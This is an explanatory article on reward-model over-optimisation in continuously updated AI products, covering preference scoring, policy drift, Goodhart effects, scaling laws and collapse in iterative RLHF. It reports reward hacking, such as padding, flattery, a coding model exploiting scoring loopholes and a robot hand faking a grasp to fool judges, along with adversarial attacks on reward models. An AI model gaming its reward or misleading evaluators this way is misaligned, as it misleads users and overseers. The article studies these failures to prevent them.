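# Over-optimising a reward model while a deployed AI model is being updated: drift, gaming and safeguards

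## How does a deployed model learn from a learned score?

Some AI products keep learning after release. The company that runs the product records what its model, called the policy, writes for users. A second model, the reward model, scores those outputs for quality, and training then changes the policy's weights so that its later outputs score higher. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. When the reward derives from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

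The score is only an estimate of true quality, which could mean the verdict of a careful human judge or the lasting benefit to the user. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after increases in the score stop improving true quality. One cause is gaming, also known as reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing better work. A laboratory that trains a model once can notice the problem and discard the result, but a live product is updated repeatedly on traffic that its earlier versions helped to shape, and users receive every version.

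### Why the score is learned

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using a reward model learned from human judgements. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, asked which was better, and fitted the reward model to the answers. Having people judge every output would have been simpler, but "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. With the reward model grading the rest, people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip.

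*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that one training cycle at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, takes in billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions. No workforce could read that much between one update and the next.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent scores. Comparisons are still noisy, though. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers at the AI company Anthropic agreed with its paid crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

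### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each item a hidden strength and assumes that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is written as e^r, the score r can be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

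Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.4 and another 1.4. The gap d is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73% of the time. The predicted share is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, and Bai and colleagues report that one point of score equals about 174 Elo points.

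The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each human comparison, training scores both answers and computes a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first answer and 1.31 if they picked the second. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, and choices the model got badly wrong change the weights most.

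The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2.4 means nothing by itself, and comparing raw scores from two reward models requires aligning their zero points first. The formula also implies that a wide enough gap makes the rater's choice almost certain, but people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random.

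Bai and colleagues found that the predicted percentages were very accurate for reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness, and slightly under-confident for models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. But they checked this on outputs much like those in the training data, and the purpose of the next step is to make the policy produce different outputs.

### One turn of the cycle

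Suppose a user asks a coding assistant why a function returns the wrong total. The current policy answers, and the company logs the question, the answer and perhaps what the user did next. The company then filters the logged questions and groups them into large batches. In many systems, the policy writes several new answers to each question, and the reward model scores them.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a simple way to update the policy from reward-model scores. The method compares two answers to the same question by their scores, without a person looking at either. It computes the Bradley-Terry probability that the first answer would win, then subtracts one half to get a training signal. With a score gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer gets a signal of +0.23 and the other −0.23. The training step makes the words of the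 higher-scoring answer more probable and those of the other less probable, each in proportion to its signal. Summing these changes over a batch of questions gives the policy's new weights.

The company then tests the new version on fixed evaluations, and often in an A/B test, a live experiment in which random groups of users get different versions. If the results are good enough, the new version replaces the old one and starts producing the next log.

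In an early precedent, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic retrained both the reward model and the policy roughly once a week for about five weeks in the final phase of their project. Crowdworkers used each new policy, and their choices became the next week's data. The reward models had become less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples, and a better policy would supply more. To test whether the fresh data helped, they trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, one set entirely from the original model and the other an even mixture that included outputs of the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is decent evidence for refreshing the data, although the improvement can't be attributed to weekly retraining alone, because a third of the mixture came from another source, the best of several sampled answers. *Improving Multimodal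 Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports two rounds of a similar loop on a single task, building towers to a person's instructions.

Neither project trained on data from the public, but companies now do. Cursor can ship a new version of Composer, its coding model, as often as every five hours. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took its social chat model through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

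### Offline, periodic and continuous updating

These systems differ in when each of the two models changes. Asghari and colleagues give definitions clean enough to use generally:

- Offline: people compare outputs of the initial policy only. The developers fit the reward model once and then train the policy against it.
- Periodic: after each tranche of comparisons the developers refit the reward model to everything gathered so far and train a new policy, which produces the outputs for the next tranche. In the DeepMind experiments a tranche was 25,600 comparisons.
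- Continuous: both models shift a little after every small batch, in these experiments 64 comparisons. The DeepMind team's word for this is "online", which invites confusion, since Bai and colleagues used the same word for their weekly retraining.

More frequent updating made better use of the data. With simulated human choices and a 9-billion-parameter policy, the periodic and continuous methods both beat the offline one on the same number of comparisons. The best continuous method, which also selected the most informative pairs to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. Continuous updating was also less stable, and earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this.

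Part of the advantage comes from using on-policy data, which means outputs from the current version of the policy. A reward model trained on an old version's outputs may have had no examples like the new version's. The loss of accuracy from this mismatch is called staleness. Christiano and colleagues saw the problem in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor keeps its cycle short partly because training on an older version's data would make over-optimisation more likely.

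These definitions don't cover every combination of update schedules a live product can use. For example, a company could update the policy every few hours against a reward model that hasn't been refitted for a month, and the reward model would quickly become outdated. The starting point for each new policy also matters. Bai and colleagues trained a new model each round, so one round's mistakes could reach the next only through the data. If training instead continues from the deployed weights, every change carries over, and the policy's accumulated movement away from its starting point is called policy drift.

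### Measuring how far the policy has moved

A count of updates is a poor guide to how differently a policy behaves. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the new policy P and an earlier one, the reference policy Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over every possible output y. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under the new policy than under the old. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows fastest when the new policy often produces outputs that the old one almost never produced.

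Suppose a policy has only two possible answers and at first gives each half the time. If training moves it to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though people in the field often call it one. A real language model has far too many possible outputs to sum over, so engineers estimate the divergence from a sample.

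Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers, 6 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning usually diverges much further for the same gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study from OpenAI, therefore advises against using nats to compare different methods, though they can be used to compare two runs of the same method.

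The choice of reference policy matters more in a live product than in a single training run. Gao and colleagues measured drift from the policy as it stood before any reinforcement learning. The DeepMind and Meta teams both used a moving average of versions, which follows the policy as it changes. If the policy with two answers raises the probability of one answer from 50% to 90% in four updates of 10 percentage points, each update moves it at most 0.04 nats from the version just before, and the four add up to about 0.10. Measured from the start, the policy has moved 0.37 nats. A team that compares each version only with the previous one can therefore miss a large overall drift, because each change looks small and safe.

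### Learned scores and direct measurements

Some rewards are measured directly instead of being predicted by a learned model. A program can run tests on a piece of code and record whether they passed, or check a sum against the known answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats training on such "verifiable rewards" as a separate method from training on preferences. Clicks, thumbs-up reactions and edits that the user keeps are also direct measurements, because they are records of what users did.

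Using feedback directly as the reward removes the need to predict it, but the feedback can still reward the wrong behaviour. A user may give a thumbs-up to flattery, and a test suite can miss a bug. Cursor builds its reward from users' reactions, and its engineers still had to close loopholes that Composer had learned to exploit.

Products often mix the two kinds. Meta's team combined Bradley-Terry models, fitted to the choices of trained annotators, with smaller models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The smaller models fall between the two kinds because they learned from real user reactions but can only estimate how users would react to a new reply.

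### A stand-in for the human judge

Checking whether a policy has been over-optimised requires measuring true quality, which brings back the cost of human labels that learned scores were meant to reduce. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. This gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The team used the labels to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score, which first rose and then fell.

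*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same method as a way to study over-optimisation without expensive human feedback. The models have since grown, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters to train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

This method is limited because a gold reward model is also a learned score. The experiments measure how far a small model departs from a large one, but not how far the large one departs from people. The gold model of Gao and colleagues also always chose the output it scored higher, and no group of human raters is that consistent. The shape of the curves is therefore probably a better guide to live products than the exact number of nats at which they turn.

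Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, so testing it on new examples reveals the problem. An over-optimised policy can score well even on new prompts because the score itself is flawed, so testing it with the same reward model will not reveal the problem.

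## Why does quality fall while the score keeps rising, and how soon?

An over-optimised policy scores well because the score is flawed. Depending on the kind of error in the score, the flaw can make the policy worse or only make training less efficient.

The general problem goes by the name of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides the problem into four kinds:

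- Regressional: the score equals quality plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise.
- Extremal: the score tracks quality on ordinary outputs but not on unusual ones.
- Causal: the score depends on a feature that accompanies good work without making it good.
- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the score.

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for the adversarial kind of over-optimisation, and warned that their results might no longer hold once models became capable of it.

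### Noise alone only slows progress

Suppose quality varies between outputs with variance Var(X), and the reward model adds independent noise with variance Var(Z). If both follow a normal distribution, an output that scores s points above average has an expected quality above average of:

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

A very high score usually means that an output is good and also that noise happened to raise its score. The formula splits any gain in score between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. With a quality variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, two thirds of the gain is in quality, so a score gain of 3 brings a quality gain of 2. If the noise variance were 2, the same score gain would bring a quality gain of only 1.

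The fraction can become very small, but it can't become negative. If this were the only error, more training would always improve quality, though by less than the score rose. But the quality that Gao and colleagues measured eventually fell, so there must have been another kind of error too.

### What turns gains into losses

One cause is that the policy learns to produce outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose the answers in the human comparisons run from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones are better because they leave less out. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which is correct within that range. No comparison includes a rambling 2,000-word answer, so nothing corrects the reward model when it scores one highly. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

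Large reward models have this weakness too. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find outputs that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. The attack worked more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. Ordinary training produces such failures less often. In a smaller test, a policy trained for three times the best number of steps produced them on about 8% of new prompts.

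The score can also depend on features that only correlated with quality in the training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible, then compared the choices of reward models with those of human judges. The exaggerated features made reward models more likely to choose an answer (a correlation of +0.36) and people slightly less likely to (−0.12). The bias in the training data was sometimes small. When only one answer used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54% of the time, yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon test pairs.

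Training the policy then enlarges the error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight bias towards length in the preference data. People mildly dislike padding, so a policy that keeps adding it can eventually lose more quality than it gained. If padding were harmless, learning to pad would only waste effort, much as selecting for noise does.

### Rare but very large errors

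An error can also do great damage by being rare and large. Suppose one output in 1,000 triggers a fault that gives it the highest possible score, although its quality is only average. For every other output the score equals the quality exactly, measured in standard deviations from the average. A person who checked 300 ordinary outputs would probably never see the fault, but best-of-n sampling finds it:

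| Answers sampled | Divergence (nats) | Chance that the fault appears | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 2% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

Quality rises, then falls back to its starting level, while the average score keeps rising. If the faulty outputs were one standard deviation worse than average, quality would end up one standard deviation below where it started.

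A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are not very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is useless, which it calls the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful, the strong form. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considered what happens when one accepts only outputs above a certain score and keeps raising that threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than quality does, expected quality falls back to the average, much as in the table. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing.

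Real errors are probably not independent of quality, which can make the problem worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which the largest errors tend to occur on the worst outputs, so selecting for the score drives quality towards its lowest possible value.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 outputs from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores, on strings that the chat model would almost never write. These results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary outputs, but a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a fault that appears once in a million, and the attack by Bukharin and colleagues shows that training a policy can expose faults that sampling misses. On present evidence, unfamiliar outputs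 are a more likely cause of the fall in quality than heavy-tailed noise. Gao and colleagues gave the same explanation for their results.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In an early study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, training each to a different degree against the same reward model. People then compared their summaries with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries with higher scores were the ones people liked less.

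Every point on such a curve requires new human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead to plot their many curves. They set the scale of the gold scores so that the starting policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter model, averaged 0, and related later scores to the policy's distance from that start.

Their formulas use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √K, where K is the divergence from the starting policy in nats:

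- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

R is the gold score, which stands for true quality. The values of a and b come from fitting the formula to the measurements and differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, a describes how quickly quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors later reduce it. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise reduces a, and that b comes mostly from failures on unfamiliar outputs.

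The researchers tried several formulas and kept those that fitted best, so no theory guarantees that the formulas hold. The one for reinforcement learning is wrong very close to zero, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using samples of up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model chose from 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". When it chose from 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. Its own score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores for individual questions fluctuate like this, and the curve is smooth only when they are averaged over many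 questions.

### Where quality peaks

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2bd, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b), or K = a²/(4b²) nats, where its height is a²/(4b). It falls back to its starting level at d = a/b, which takes four times as many nats. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks at 4 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gain is gone at 16 nats.

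For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b × ln d − b. Setting it to zero gives:

ln d = a/b − 1, so K = e^(2(a/b − 1))

At the peak, quality is b × d above its starting level. It returns to that level when ln d = a/b, at K = e^(2a/b), which is always e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak.

Now take a = 1 and b = 0.4. At the peak, ln d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5 and K = e³, or about 20 nats. Quality is back to zero when ln d = 2.5, at K = e⁵, or about 148 nats. The rest of the curve looks like this:

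| Divergence (nats) | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.8 |

In these experiments, the reward model's score grew roughly in proportion to d. From 20 to 148 nats, the gain in score would therefore grow by a factor of 2.7, while the gain in quality would disappear entirely.

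The top of the curve is broad, so a team that stops too early loses little. Stopping at 10 nats, half the ideal divergence, gives up 5% of the possible gain, and going on to 40 nats gives up 7%. The peak is much harder to predict, because b appears in an exponent. Quality peaks at 20 nats when b is 0.4, but it would peak at 7 nats if b were 0.5 and at 106 if b were 0.3.

To convert nats into time, we need to know how fast the policy moves. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, K grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows by about the same amount with each step. (Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on quality as stopping early.) Suppose each update to a live product adds 0.1 to d, and the company ships an update every five hours without changing its reward model. With the values above, quality would peak after 45 updates, or about nine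 days, and the whole gain would be gone after 122 updates, or about 25 days. The 0.1 figure is invented, and a real team would have to measure its own.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allow more optimisation before quality falls. In the reinforcement learning runs, the coefficient a stayed about the same for every size of reward model, while b fell steadily as the reward model grew, which makes quality peak later and at a higher level.

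More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the results, but going over the same ones four times did not.

Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same divergence. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher level.

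A more recent experiment suggests that larger policies can over-optimise sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. When the reward model reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best quality around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when the main records ended at about step 460. When the reward model answered immediately, larger policies simply reached higher quality. These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones, because a larger policy may move further with each step and still peak at the same number of nats.

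Raychev and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts how well it trains a policy. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate at comparing stories written by people than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched experiments, the immediate judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold model. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. A policy trained with the same judge before that judge had any special training ended at 542. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so these experiments can't show that reasoning itself was the problem.

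Even between two versions of one judge, the more accurate version may not train the better policy. One reasoning judge was 79% accurate after 250 training steps and 82% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. A company that picks its reward model by accuracy on old comparisons could therefore pick the wrong one.

### How much divergence can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible answer comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question. A developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move K nats from its starting point. The average gain in quality can then be no larger than:

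σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two quantities, the amount of data or how far optimisation moves the policy, limits the gain, and increasing the other can't make up for it.

The proof derives a separate limit from each quantity:

- Divergence: the starting policy chooses answers without knowing their quality. A standard inequality restricts how much any average can change when a distribution moves by K nats. Here it implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. The tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).
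- Data: M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The data reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one brings no gain on average. The policy therefore can't do better than someone who knew the exact quality of those 2pM answers and picked the best. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

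Aouad and colleagues also showed that a well-designed set of comparisons can come close to this limit. Their design compares every pair among about √(2M) answers. When M and K are large, its gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the maximum.

The sensible amount of divergence is roughly ln(pM) nats, where the two limits meet. Stopping earlier leaves some of the data's value unused, and going further risks over-optimisation. This amount grows logarithmically with the data, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 (ln 10) more nats.

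Suppose that p, the share of answers relevant to a typical question, is 1%. With 100,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at 7.6 nats and the largest possible gain is 3.9 standard deviations. With a million comparisons, they meet at 9.9 nats and the largest possible gain is 4.5 standard deviations, so ten times the labelling raises it by only 14%. Supporting 10 extra nats would take about 22,000 times as many comparisons. In practice p is hard to measure, so the formula is more useful for deciding how far to extend a divergence limit when new data arrive than for choosing the initial limit.

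To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 judgements from their much larger gold model. They then took 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, had each reward model choose the best of n answers, and recorded the highest average gold score across the values of n. The theory predicts that this peak grows in proportion to the square root of ln M.

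For the smallest reward model, the predicted form, √(ln M), explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. For the two larger reward models, the predicted form fitted significantly better than all three alternatives. When the team made the labels noisy, changing about a third of them, the predicted form still explained about 95% of the variation, though ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model. These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

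The practical rule about nats needs more caution. The figure of 2.3 nats comes from the theory, because the fits cover how high quality gets but not the divergence at which it peaks. The team didn't train a policy but used best-of-n sampling and a calculation that approximates ideal reinforcement learning, and actual reinforcement learning uses many more nats for the same gain. The theory also assumes that the developer chooses all comparisons before learning anything about quality, so it doesn't cover a company that retrains its reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's outputs.

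### What a gold model can't show about people

Experiments with a perfectly consistent gold reward model may make over-optimisation look milder than it would be with people. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, over-optimisation appeared clearly with real annotators, but it appeared with simulated annotators only after the developers made the simulated choices more variable.

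The gold model can also be wrong in ways that the experiment cannot detect. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model on votes for Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of votes on new pairs. But when they examined one of the policies at the point where the gold model rated it most highly, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would surely have objected, but the gold model compared only two at a time. When the researchers used a different, much larger model to compare policies trained by the two kinds of judge, it chose those of the immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

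Size alone doesn't solve this. Bukharin and colleagues successfully attacked, among others, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the same Nemotron family as the gold model in the 2026 experiments.

Even real human labels are an imperfect measure of what people want. Gao and colleagues point to a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so, because the people judging it chose what appeared right to them. Gold-model experiments leave out this gap between human judgements and intentions, so in a live product, true quality could peak earlier than the experiments suggest.

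### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known of the methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the answer people chose relative to the one they rejected, and a setting controls how strongly it holds the policy near its starting point. DPO would avoid over-optimisation if the only cause were a separate reward model giving inaccurate scores to unfamiliar outputs.

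Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven different limits on divergence, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original summaries. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Policies with loose limits often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest policy over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

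Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in K. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support the view that win rates rise and then fall as d increases, but they don't show which formula is correct.

This happens because comparisons leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, and two comparisons. In one comparison a person chose A over B, and in the other a person chose B over A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable, so a policy that gives each of them half the probability has the same loss as one that almost always answers C, which nobody has judged. Training can end at either policy. In a small simulation, the team found that all three methods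 shifted probability towards sequences absent from the data.

Judging new outputs from the current policy reduces this problem, because those outputs include the answers that have become more probable. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which methods that learned only from a fixed dataset lost more quality than methods that kept sampling from the current policy, although both eventually over-optimised.

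## What changes when the policy produces the data that retrains its own reward model?

A company that retrains its reward model on judgements of the current policy's outputs can correct errors as the policy exposes them. But the reward model also influences which outputs the policy produces, so its errors can distort the data that should correct them.

In periodic updating, people compare one policy's answers, and their choices help train the reward model for the next policy. They can't judge answers that the policy doesn't write. Suppose the policy gives a certain kind of good answer once in 10,000 attempts. A round of 1,000 judged answers has about a 10% chance of including one. If the reward model wrongly scores such answers low, training might make them as rare as one in a million, which would reduce the chance to 0.1%. The error is then likely to survive because people rarely see the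 answers that would expose it. In a live product, the questions can change too, since people may stop asking about tasks that the product handles badly.

Developers sometimes add a bonus to encourage unfamiliar answers, but Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that one common design leads to the same policies as training without it when there is a KL penalty. This penalty lowers the reward as the policy diverges from a reference policy. The bonus raises scores for the answers a policy trained with the penalty would give, which are mostly answers the reference policy already gave.

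### How an error can outlast correct labels

As the policy optimises against the reward model, answers the model underrates disappear from the retraining data and answers it overrates become common. Judges should therefore identify overrated answers quickly, but several things can prevent their judgements from correcting the reward model.

One change is that retraining corrects the reward model's errors, but only after the policy has trained on them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, split each reward model score into true quality plus an error. The training step doesn't distinguish between them, so it moves the policy towards overrated answers as readily as towards good ones. Judges then mark the overrated answers down, and the next reward model scores them correctly. By then the policy has moved on to answers that nobody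 has judged, where it can find a new error.

Successful gaming can also reduce the number of comparisons that reveal it. Suppose half of all answers open with flattery. If the policy writes both answers in each pair independently, half the pairs contain one flattering answer and one plain one, and people's choices between them show how much flattery sways them. When 95% of answers open with flattery, only 9.5% of pairs contain one of each, and at 99% only about 2% do.

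A reward model may also be too simple to describe what people want. Gauthier and colleagues proved that a retraining loop with a very simple reward model can settle on a poor policy even when every label is correct. The following example applies their proof to a small case.

Suppose an output consists of two numbers, the amount of useful detail and the amount of padding. People want (2, 0), and an output's quality is 10 × e^(−0.3 × distance²), where distance is how far the output is from that point. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of the two numbers, and both weights start at 0.2. The policy picks the output with the highest score after subtracting a penalty of 0.1 × (detail² + padding²), which stands in for a KL penalty. Its best choice is always five times the weights, so it starts at (1, 1).

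The judge correctly reports a quality of 5.5 for this output, but the reward model gave it only 0.4. Retraining raises the score by increasing both weights equally, because the output contained equal amounts of detail and padding. The policy responds with more of both, and the cycle repeats:

| Output | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 1.0) | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| (2.0, 2.0) | 1.6 | 3.0 |
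| (2.3, 2.3) | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The loop stops at the last row, where the policy produces only one output and the reward model scores it exactly right. Checking the reward model on current outputs would find no error, and judging more of them would change nothing. Judging an output with less padding would reveal the problem, but the policy never produces such an output.

More varied data wouldn't fully solve this, because a weighted sum can't represent a peak. Even if the reward model gave padding no weight, the policy would overshoot to about (4, 0), where quality is 3.1.

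Gauthier and colleagues found a similar pattern with small neural networks. When their reward model had two layers of 32 units and trained on the latest 50 judged outputs, the standard loop stayed far from the best policy. Widening the layers to 256 units almost eliminated the problem. Keeping the latest 500 outputs didn't reliably help the smaller reward model, but keeping the entire history brought the policy close to the best one. A small reward model is most at risk because correcting its scores in one region can make them less accurate in another, and without the old data, training doesn't correct those new errors.

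### The policy as leader, the reward model as follower

Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. They analyse it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here the policy leads and the reward model follows. For any policy weights θ, retraining produces the reward model φ*(θ) that best fits the judgements of that policy's outputs.

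The policy's objective J is its average score minus the KL penalty. Changing the policy's weights changes J directly, by changing the outputs, and also indirectly, by changing the next reward model:

full gradient = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ × dφ*/dθ

Standard training uses only the ordinary policy gradient, ∂J/∂θ, which treats the reward model as fixed. The product on the right, the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the policy would alter the next reward model and how that would change the policy's average score.

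The researchers calculate the steering term with influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without refitting the model. If the model were just an average of ratings, currently 6, a rating of 9 would raise it, a 2 would lower it, and another 6 would leave it unchanged. For a reward model, the influence of a judged answer is the direction and distance it would move the model's weights. An answer has a large influence if the reward model is badly wrong about it and the other data do little to constrain the weights.

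The full gradient turns out to equal an ordinary policy gradient with an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

I(x, y) is the influence of answer y to question x, and g is the direction of change in the reward model's weights that would raise the policy's average score fastest. The adjustment is positive if judging the answer would generally raise the policy's scores, and negative if it would lower them. Overrated answers usually get a negative adjustment, because honest judgements of them lower the scores.

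This doesn't prove that a policy following the full gradient would serve people better, since the adjustment favours anything that raises future scores. An underrated answer about cooking could earn a bonus because judging it would also raise the scores of bad answers about medicine. The paper proves that the standard loop can end badly, but it has only experimental evidence that foresight leads to better results.

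### Foresighted policy optimisation

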